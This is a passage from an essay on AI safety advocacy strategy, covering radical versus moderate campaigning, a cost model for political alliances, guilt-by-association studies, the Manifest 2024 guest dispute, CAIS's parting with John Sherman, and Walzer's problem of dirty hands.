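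Activists also argue that radicals and insiders can complement each other. A PauseAI volunteer describes a "pincer movement", in which radicals prepare an audience for the moderates. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK cites the British abolitionists, who combined lobbying in Parliament with a popular campaign. However, they took 20 years to end the slave trade and another three decades to abolish slavery.

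The attack on Altman's home was the kind of event Leicht feared. Yet within six months, dozens of members of Congress were calling for urgent action on AI, and the heads of two labs wanted AI development to slow down. The Hugging Face breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation may have offset the damage from the attack. Even so, a violent act by someone linked to a protest group did not discredit the whole cause.

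### Does protest cloud the protester's judgment?

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), Buck Shlegeris discusses how campaigning affects the campaigners. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research and spends much of his time trying to persuade lab staff to adopt fairly cheap safety measures. He calls people who work this way moderates. He calls people who campaign for costly restrictions on AI development radicals, so PauseAI counts as radical even though its methods are lawful.

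Shlegeris argues that moderates have a better audience. Lab employees know the subject, notice when moderates are bluffing and attack the weak points in their arguments. Moderates also learn from these employees, so they expect to change their own minds. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know much less and may not listen unless someone catches their attention. That rewards confidence and slogans over accuracy. Shlegeris thinks the effect is large, and that many radicals he meets are sloppy and out of touch with reality.

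He doesn't claim that this makes the moderates' strategy correct. He also thinks working inside a lab puts a person's judgment at risk, and he advises the labs from outside.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that moderates had a poor record. He cited a 2020 Open Philanthropy forecast that put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050, and an early report in which Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He thought people had settled on these numbers because they sounded reasonable to their friends. Other readers objected that the forecast had very wide error bars and gave about a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and Yudkowsky accepted a correction to his account of Carlsmith's report. Another reader pointed out that a person can hold extreme beliefs and still choose moderate methods, and Shlegeris was defending the methods.

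A more damaging objection was that moderates may reason better only because they ask easier questions. It is easier to work out which small precaution a lab might adopt than how governments could prevent extinction. One critic compared this to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Shlegeris could reply that small precautions may be worth having anyway. He says his group's work is part of the reason labs are now researching and planning to use AI control, a set of techniques for limiting the damage a misaligned model can do. A sceptic thought the idea was so obvious that the labs would have taken it up without him.

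Lab employees also have blind spots. A moderate who has to convince them will learn which assumptions they never question, and may stop questioning those assumptions too. Becoming friends with the employees makes it even harder to conclude that their work is endangering the world. One reader said that conservative Supreme Court justices drift leftwards with age, perhaps because their friends live in Washington. Another replied that moderates mostly deal with the labs' safety researchers, who are not usually the ones doing harm.

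The volunteer and former machine learning engineer who described the pincer movement told Shlegeris that his picture of radicals did not match the volunteer's experience at PauseAI. The organisers of a campaign over DeepMind's testing commitments had considered how the company's staff would feel about it. But the volunteer admitted struggling to have real two-way conversations with people at the labs, and Shlegeris counts such conversations as an advantage moderates have.

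Shlegeris seems right about the technical facts, which lab staff know best. He is less convincing on whether the labs should be building these systems, since lab employees have chosen to build them and are paid for it. A radical can get some of the same benefit by seeking out well-informed opponents. One reader imagined a PauseAI donor who still wants Anthropic's defenders to think them well informed, and who can state those defenders' case in terms they would accept.

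That advice conflicts with Leicht's. If radicals regularly discuss their plans with moderates and lab staff, they will probably make fewer mistakes, but outsiders will find it harder to believe that the groups are separate. Public debates would be safer than shared offices or funding, because everyone can see that the two sides disagree.

### Protesting against people who partly agree

Unlike oil companies or segregationists, the labs' leaders concede much of the protesters' case. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, notes that the September march came just after Amodei endorsed slowing the AI race. Trazzi himself said that industry leaders had asked the government to regulate AI and that it had rebuffed them. If so, protesters need to persuade politicians to act more than they need to convince the labs of the danger. That would make City Hall a more sensible place to finish than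 another lab, though the federal government would be a better target.

The climate studies are also an imperfect guide for AI because they measure whether protest makes people more or less favourable to a group or policy, not how high a priority they give the issue. The public already wants AI slowed, so a protest that slightly annoys people but makes AI a higher priority for them could help this cause more than it would help a cause whose aims the public rejects. The protest could still do harm if it convinced people that only cranks worry about extinction.

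A positive radical flank effect might even help Anthropic rather than independent safety groups. A voter who has just watched Stop AI chain a door might well see Anthropic as the moderate wing of AI safety, although nobody sees an oil company as the moderate wing of the climate movement. If the contrast with the protesters makes Anthropic's preferred bill look like a sensible compromise, they will have helped pass a weaker law than the safety groups want. Independent safety groups can reduce that risk by publishing a stronger bill of their own, so that voters and legislators don't compare the protesters' demands only with Anthropic's bill.

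Protesters can also hope to win over lab employees. Many already share the protesters' fears, and some have resigned over them, whereas civil rights marchers had little chance of recruiting sheriff's deputies. An engineer with doubts might stop to talk to a hunger striker on the way to work. The engineer is less likely to stop for a crowd shouting obscenities about the boss, and may avoid protesters altogether after a firebombing. PauseAI's complaint about Gemini's missing safety report was easier for such people to support, because a DeepMind employee could agree with it and keep working there.

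## Weighing reputational and political costs

After the attack on Sam Altman's home, PauseAI had to answer questions about a man it had never given any role. Groups can be harmed by associates they did not choose, but they can at least try to estimate the potential harm before choosing a partner.

### A model of one alliance

Suppose that a campaign for a law on AI safety tests could add a partner whose other views many of its members dislike. The value of accepting is:

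Value = *V* × (*g* − *a* − *c* − *o*) − *H*

*V* is the value of passing the law, and *g* is how much the partner's votes, money or audience raise the chance of passing it. If the partner would have backed the law anyway, *g* is zero. Three losses lower the chance of success: *a* from allies who leave, *c* from damaged credibility, and *o* from later obligations, such as having to keep quiet about the partner's own bill. *H* is the harm the partner does elsewhere with the strength or respectability it gains from the alliance.

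The numbers in this example are invented. The partner adds 4 percentage points to the law's chance of passing, but the departure of other allies reduces it by 1 point and later obligations reduce it by 0.5. Passing the law is worth 1,000, and the harm elsewhere is 10. If lost credibility reduces the chance by another 1 point, the alliance still raises it by 1.5 points overall. That increase is worth 15, so the alliance's overall value is 15 − 10 = 5.

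The credibility loss is the most uncertain of these numbers because campaigners rarely learn which officials have stopped reading their emails, whereas they can count the groups that threaten to leave. The table varies the credibility loss, first for an ordinary law and then for one on which human survival depends.

| Credibility loss (points) | Change in chance of success (points) | Value if success is worth 1,000 | Value if success is worth 1,000,000 |
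| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +2.5 | +15 | +24,990 |
| 1 | +1.5 | +5 | +14,990 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −5 | +4,990 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −15 | −5,010 |

Raising the stakes changes whether the alliance is worthwhile in only one row. For an ordinary law, the alliance is worthwhile if the credibility loss is below 1.5 points, and this limit rises to just under 2.5 when survival is at stake. Beyond that, the alliance makes success less likely, so higher stakes make it more harmful.

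An alliance should help on average, not just in the most likely case. Suppose an alliance's benefits raise the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points, but there is an 80% chance that lost credibility lowers it by 1 point and a 20% chance that a scandal lowers it by 10. The average loss is 2.8 points, so the alliance lowers the chance of success by 0.3 points on average, even though it will probably help.

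The third row worries critics. The harm to outsiders is the same in both columns, but it determines the decision when the law is worth 1,000 and barely affects it when the law is worth 1,000,000. At the higher value, raising the chance of success by a thousandth of a percentage point is enough to offset a harm of 10. Nobody can estimate a partner's contribution that precisely, so an advocate could excuse almost any harm by slightly overestimating *g*.

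One reply is that a single law never guarantees survival, so an advocate should count only the amount by which it would lower the risk. Even then, a law that lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves 8 million lives in expectation, and raising its chance of passing by 1.5 percentage points is worth 120,000 lives. Few partners would do that much harm elsewhere. Anyone who wants outsiders' interests to count for more needs a moral reason or a reason to distrust the estimate.

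### Guilt by association

Psychologists have found that people judge others by the company they keep, even when the company is accidental. In experiments that Michelle Hebl and Laura Mannix published in 2003, people rated a male job applicant lower if they had seen him sitting near a heavy woman, even if the two had no relationship.

The effect can also spread indirectly. In experiments Eva Walther published in 2002, people saw two neutral faces together and later saw one of them paired with a face they disliked. Afterwards they also liked the other neutral face less, although it had never appeared with the disliked one. An AI safety researcher who avoids a controversial figure might therefore still lose some standing by working with someone who associates with that figure.

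Political experiments are more relevant to the advocates' problem. Stephen Nicholson studied Americans during the 2008 presidential election and found that people moved away from a policy when they learned that the other party's leader supported it. Support from their own party's leader did little to attract them. If this applies to AI, Steve Bannon's support for safety tests could lose more Democratic votes than it gains Republican ones. But Bannon isn't a party leader, and a statement he signs alongside Democrats gives readers conflicting signals about which side it belongs to.

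Listening to opponents can also damage an advocate's reputation. Mohamed Hussein and Christian Wheeler reported in 2024 that people often thought less of members of their own party who were receptive to the other side, largely because they saw the other side as immoral. An advocate who goes to a conservative conference may lose allies before persuading anyone there.

None of these studies measured how long the damage lasts or whether it changes votes in Congress. A legislator who has worked with a group for years knows far more about it than a study participant knows about a face on a screen. Association doesn't always do harm, since moderate groups gained a little support in some of the radical flank experiments. The evidence supports putting *c* above zero in most alliances with unpopular partners, but it doesn't show whether *c* should be 1 or 3, and the table depends on that difference.

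### The Manifest dispute

Manifest is a festival about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Manifold Markets, a company that runs such a market, and Manifund, a grant-making nonprofit, held it in Berkeley in June 2024. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Joe Carlsmith were among the 57 speakers listed on its website, though it was not an AI safety event.

A week later The Guardian published an article about the venue, Lighthaven, which often hosts gatherings of rationalists and effective altruists. The article said that influential people in those movements mixed there with people linked to eugenics and scientific racism. It also covered a claim by FTX's administrators that the exchange's money had helped buy the building, which the venue's director denied.

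The article contained many mistakes, but some attendees thought it was right about the guests. One of them wrote *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* under a pseudonym, for fear of harming future dealings with the rationalist community. The writer counted eight special guests at Manifest and a related event, LessOnline, whom they associated with eugenics or with claims about innate racial differences. The writer said these guests had attracted an audience that came for those subjects and sounded out strangers about them. The writer had otherwise enjoyed the events and would probably go again, but wanted effective altruists to keep more distance from rationalists.

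Austin (2024) defended the invitations in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?*. Austin had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests, looking for notable people who had something interesting to share and whom attendees would want to hear. The best-known of the disputed guests was Richard Hanania, a writer who says he has abandoned his earlier extremism. Austin found some of Hanania's Twitter posts distasteful but valued his support for prediction markets, which included writing to a federal regulator on behalf of one. In Austin's view, what a speaker can contribute matters much more than whether there is something discreditable in their past.

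Defenders of the festival also thought that a prediction market needs people who disagree enough to bet against each other, and that meeting in person reminds opponents that the other side is human. The blogger TracingWoodgrains argued that Hanania, whom critics saw as bringing far-right ideas into the mainstream, also gave his right-leaning readers arguments against factory farming and for open borders. An attendee wrote in Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024) that the festival was "really about everything intellectual" and called the Guardian's reporting lamentable.

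Some defenders of open discussion also argue that people who are good at AI safety tend to be sceptical and hate censorship, so a community that bans controversial topics will attract fewer of them. But some capable people stay away because of those same topics, and nobody seems to have surveyed both groups to find out which is larger.

Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, was one of those who stayed away. Wildeford wanted to talk about forecasting without having to "balance out" guests with offensive views on race. TracingWoodgrains pointed out that Wildeford had misdescribed one of Hanania's essays, and Wildeford withdrew that example but kept the objection. TracingWoodgrains then said that if it came to a choice between Wildeford and Hanania, Wildeford should stay away.

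Isa, a black attendee, nearly stayed away too, because of Hanania. Isa walked past a conversation in which somebody asked Hanania why black people "perform so poorly in so many domains". Many of the more provocative guests were very kind to Isa, who had a good time overall but thought plenty of reasonable people would not have. Isa asked the festival's defenders not to treat such people's reaction as a lack of curiosity.

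Attendees gave the festival an average of 9.0 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, but this figure excludes people who decided not to come. Months earlier, the organisers had worried that too many provocative guests would drive reasonable people away and so become a larger share of those who remained. If 10 of 100 guests are provocative and 40 of the others stay away, the provocative share rises from 10% to 17%, which may put off a few more. Austin tried to prevent this by inviting people who were "warm, kind and gracious", and later thought they could have done more of it.

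The main fault in Austin's approach was judging guests mostly one at a time. It is easy to defend inviting one controversial guest who has something to say about prediction markets, but eight guests with a reputation for being interested in race and heredity can attract their own audience, as the pseudonymous attendee said they did, and the eighth invitation does more damage than the first.

The costs also fell on people who had no say in the invitations. A member of the venue's team asked whether effective altruists were supposed to distance themselves from the venue (which had rented out its space), the prediction market, the festival, or anything vaguely rationalist. It was a fair question, but newspaper readers won't distinguish carefully between them. Manifund also handled PauseAI US's money and legal status as its fiscal sponsor, so an AI safety campaign could suffer for a guest list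 drawn up by a prediction market company.

In the model's terms, most of the disputed guests gave AI safety advocates no *g*, so even a small loss of credibility meant that their presence harmed the cause on balance. The exception was Brian Chau, an opponent of restrictions on AI whom Austin invited partly to debate Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, because advocates do learn something from a capable opponent on their own subject. The organisers were running a festival of ideas with different aims and could reasonably decide differently, but inviting the same guests to an AI safety conference would have been a mistake.

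### The Center for AI Safety and John Sherman

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on catastrophic risks from AI. In 2025 it hired John Sherman, a prize-winning journalist whose podcast about extinction risk had reached more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months. Its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, named him national spokesperson and promised new podcasts, video ads and work with influencers to reach people outside universities and Washington.

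A little over two weeks later, CAIS parted ways with him, after clips from his podcast had begun to circulate. In them, Sherman said the "proper reaction" to the AI race would be for people to go to the labs and "burn them down". CAIS said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. According to Transformer, Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they learned that companies were risking their lives.

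CAIS had wanted strong language. Its own announcement quoted Sherman saying that extinction meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". Someone who believes that can hardly discuss it dispassionately. But calling arson the proper reaction to a terrible danger goes further than describing the danger, and CAIS could reasonably draw the line there.

Several people on the Effective Altruism Forum thought CAIS had given in to a pressure campaign. dirk, in *dirk's quick takes*, read Sherman's remark as a prediction about what the public would do if it understood the risk. On that reading, CAIS had punished him for an honest opinion and made his accusers look right. Another participant thought CAIS should never have hired him if it was going to dismiss him over something like this. These complaints also reflect a political worry, since opponents who get one person fired have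 a reason to search the next person's recordings.

Other participants defended the decision. One said that people needed to say such things, but perhaps at a different organisation, because Sherman's words could make it much harder for his colleagues to build alliances. Another argued that a public figure has to consider the most disturbed listener as well as the typical one. This led to a quarrel over the legal definition of incitement, which in the United States broadly requires speech intended and likely to produce lawless action very soon. Sherman's remark probably fell well short of that, but CAIS was choosing a spokesperson, and many lawful statements disqualify someone from speaking for a charity.

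CAIS was probably right to part with him, mainly because of his job. People take a spokesperson's words as the organisation's own, whereas an ally who says something reckless embarrasses the alliance. The attack on Altman's home a year later makes the decision look even better, because CAIS would otherwise have had to condemn it through a man known for talking about burning down labs. This judgement is partly hindsight, although the risk of violence was part of the argument before the attack.

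CAIS was still associated with Sherman after parting with him. After the attack, Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* still attributed the remark to CAIS's "national spokesperson". According to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), a critic also used his interview with Holly Elmore in a 2024 documentary as evidence against PauseAI, though the critic granted that Elmore never advocated violence. In the model's terms, CAIS lost the audience Sherman would have brought and still suffered part of the credibility loss, so it would have done better to vet him by listening to more of his podcast before hiring him.

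Sherman continued campaigning at the AI Risk Network, where he could speak for himself. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety named Rochelle Nadhiri, a former Robinhood and Meta executive, as head of public engagement. The two organisations can now address different audiences without either having to answer for the other's tone.

### Dirty hands

Even if an alliance passes the test in the model, the people harmed by it may still have a complaint. The philosopher Michael Walzer examined this problem in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973). In one of his examples, a decent candidate can win an election only by making a deal with a dishonest local boss who wants control over school construction contracts. In another, a new leader must decide whether to torture a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. The leader believes torture is wrong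 but orders it to save the people inside.

Walzer thought that the leader might be right to give the order and still be guilty of a wrong. He wrote of the politician who acts and knows he has done wrong that "it is by his dirty hands that we know him". Refusing ever to commit such acts may make a person unfit to govern, but people who feel no guilt about them will commit them too easily.

A utilitarian will find this confused. If the order was the best one available, there was nothing to feel guilty about, and the guilt is at most a useful habit that discourages bad orders. Walzer replied that the habit is useful only because people believe they really have done wrong.

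On Walzer's view, the harm *H* remains even when a larger number outweighs it. An advocate who helps a nationalist politician win votes for an AI law still owes something to the immigrants the politician later mistreats. The advocate could publicly admit the harm, oppose the politician's immigration bill and give money to the people it affects. Walzer wanted something stricter than private remorse. He admired the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who accept execution as the punishment for killing, but he saw that usually nobody is in a position to punish politicians. Usually nobody can punish campaigners either, so they can easily announce that their hands are dirty and then carry on as before.

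Walzer also wrote about what becomes permissible when survival is at stake. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that Britain's bombing of German cities was defensible while a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had no other effective weapon. He condemned the bombing that came after those conditions had passed, which was most of it. He allowed such exceptions only when the danger is both imminent and of an exceptionally terrible kind.

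Extinction is clearly terrible enough for Walzer's exception. Advocates disagree about whether it is imminent, and one who expects superintelligence within two years has a better claim to the exception than one who expects it in twenty. But a particular alliance is rarely the only means left. A campaign that could get the same votes from a less objectionable partner in six months is not in the position Britain was in.

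### Limits that no calculation overrides

Some people hold that certain acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The rotten compromises described earlier are the best-known example in politics. One reason is that the people harmed have a claim against being used in this way, however many others benefit. Another, which appeals even to people who care only about results, is that campaigners are bad at recognising when an exception would be justified.

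Suppose an advocate is offered 100 alliances, each of which requires taking part in something seriously wrong. In 10 of them, the gains would justify the wrong, and accepting each one gains 20 points. Accepting any of the other 90 loses 10 points. An advocate who judges each case correctly 70% of the time accepts 7 of the good alliances, gaining 140 points, and 27 of the bad ones, losing 270, for a total of −130. Refusing all 100 scores zero, so the advocate would have to be right about 82% of the time to do better by judging each case.

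These numbers are invented, and they don't account for wishful thinking. Someone who has spent months negotiating an alliance will tend to see reasons for signing, like the engineer who wants a well-paid lab job. Fixed limits also make advocates better partners, since a union will trust a group more if it knows the group would not lie to it even to save the world.

A rule against all 100 alliances also rules out the 10 good ones, one of which might prevent extinction. That would be a decisive objection if advocates could tell which one it was. Because they usually can't, the argument supports limits that they treat as fixed when making decisions and reconsider only between decisions, with people who disagree with them present. Such limits are a very strong presumption rather than an absolute rule. Anyone who wants a limit to hold even when breaking it would certainly save everyone has to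 rely on the first reason.

It makes sense to keep such limits few and to apply them to the advocate's own conduct: no lying, no support for violence, no help with persecution. A ban on meeting people with bad opinions would rule out far more good alliances and provide much less protection.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Most alliances are well within these limits, so advocates mainly need ways to make ordinary bad outcomes less likely. The simplest is to limit the alliance to a single issue. If the allies sign a letter asking only for safety tests, they take on few obligations, and the advocates give their partner little help with its other aims. But the partner also has little reason to do more than sign. A senator who wants help with a farm bill may not spend much effort on AI for a group that has ruled out helping with anything else, and the group loses the chance of a trade that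 would have suited both.

Public disagreement protects the people whom a partner's other views might harm, and shows readers what the advocate doesn't support. It is most useful when the partner has presented an objectionable demand as AI policy, as Bannon did with the removal of Chinese nationals. But journalists may find the quarrel more interesting than the joint demand, and the partner may leave. Allies can reduce that danger by agreeing at the start that each is free to criticise the other. The experiments on association suggest that a disclaimer will only partly work, because people seem to form these impressions without considering whether two people are connected.

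A group can decide whom it won't work with and what it won't say before it gets a tempting offer. Manifest had a short list of people it would not admit because of past misconduct in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, but evidently no limit on how many guests with a similar reputation it would invite. Limits set in advance will sometimes fit badly. A rule against anyone who has ever made a racist remark would exclude people who have sincerely changed, but making an exception for them requires the judgment the rule was meant to avoid. Publishing the rule makes it harder to break quietly, but also gives opponents a standard to check every partner's past against.

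Separate organisations let advocates reach audiences that distrust each other. One group can work with churches and another with unions, and neither has to defend the other's allies. But running separate organisations costs money for extra staff and offices, and some of the groups will lobby against each other. As Leicht points out, the public is also unlikely to see groups as separate if the same funders pay for them.

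Elmore told Fortune that PauseAI vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid association with extreme views. Vetting takes staff time and turns away some willing people, which hurts a movement whose marches attract a few hundred. It also can't cover everyone who posts in a public chat room, as the case of the man accused of attacking Altman's home showed.

Finally, partners can agree on conditions for leaving. An advocate might plan to withdraw if the partner endorses violence, makes new demands in the alliance's name, or backs a version of the law without the safety tests. Suppose that, in the earlier example with a one in five chance of scandal, leaving promptly cuts the damage from 10 points to 6. The average credibility loss falls from 2.8 points to 2, and the alliance now raises the chance of success by 0.5 points instead of lowering it by 0.3. But a partner who knows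 that the advocate may leave will probably commit less. If the partner's contribution falls from 4 points to 3.5 as a result, the 0.5-point gain disappears.

The conditions also have to be specific enough that someone will act on them. A condition such as "if the relationship becomes harmful" leaves the decision to people who have become friends with the partner and don't want to admit a mistake. A better condition names an event and a person outside the negotiations who decides whether it has happened. Even then, the group should expect people to keep bringing up the partner for years, as they did with CAIS over a man it had employed for just over two weeks.
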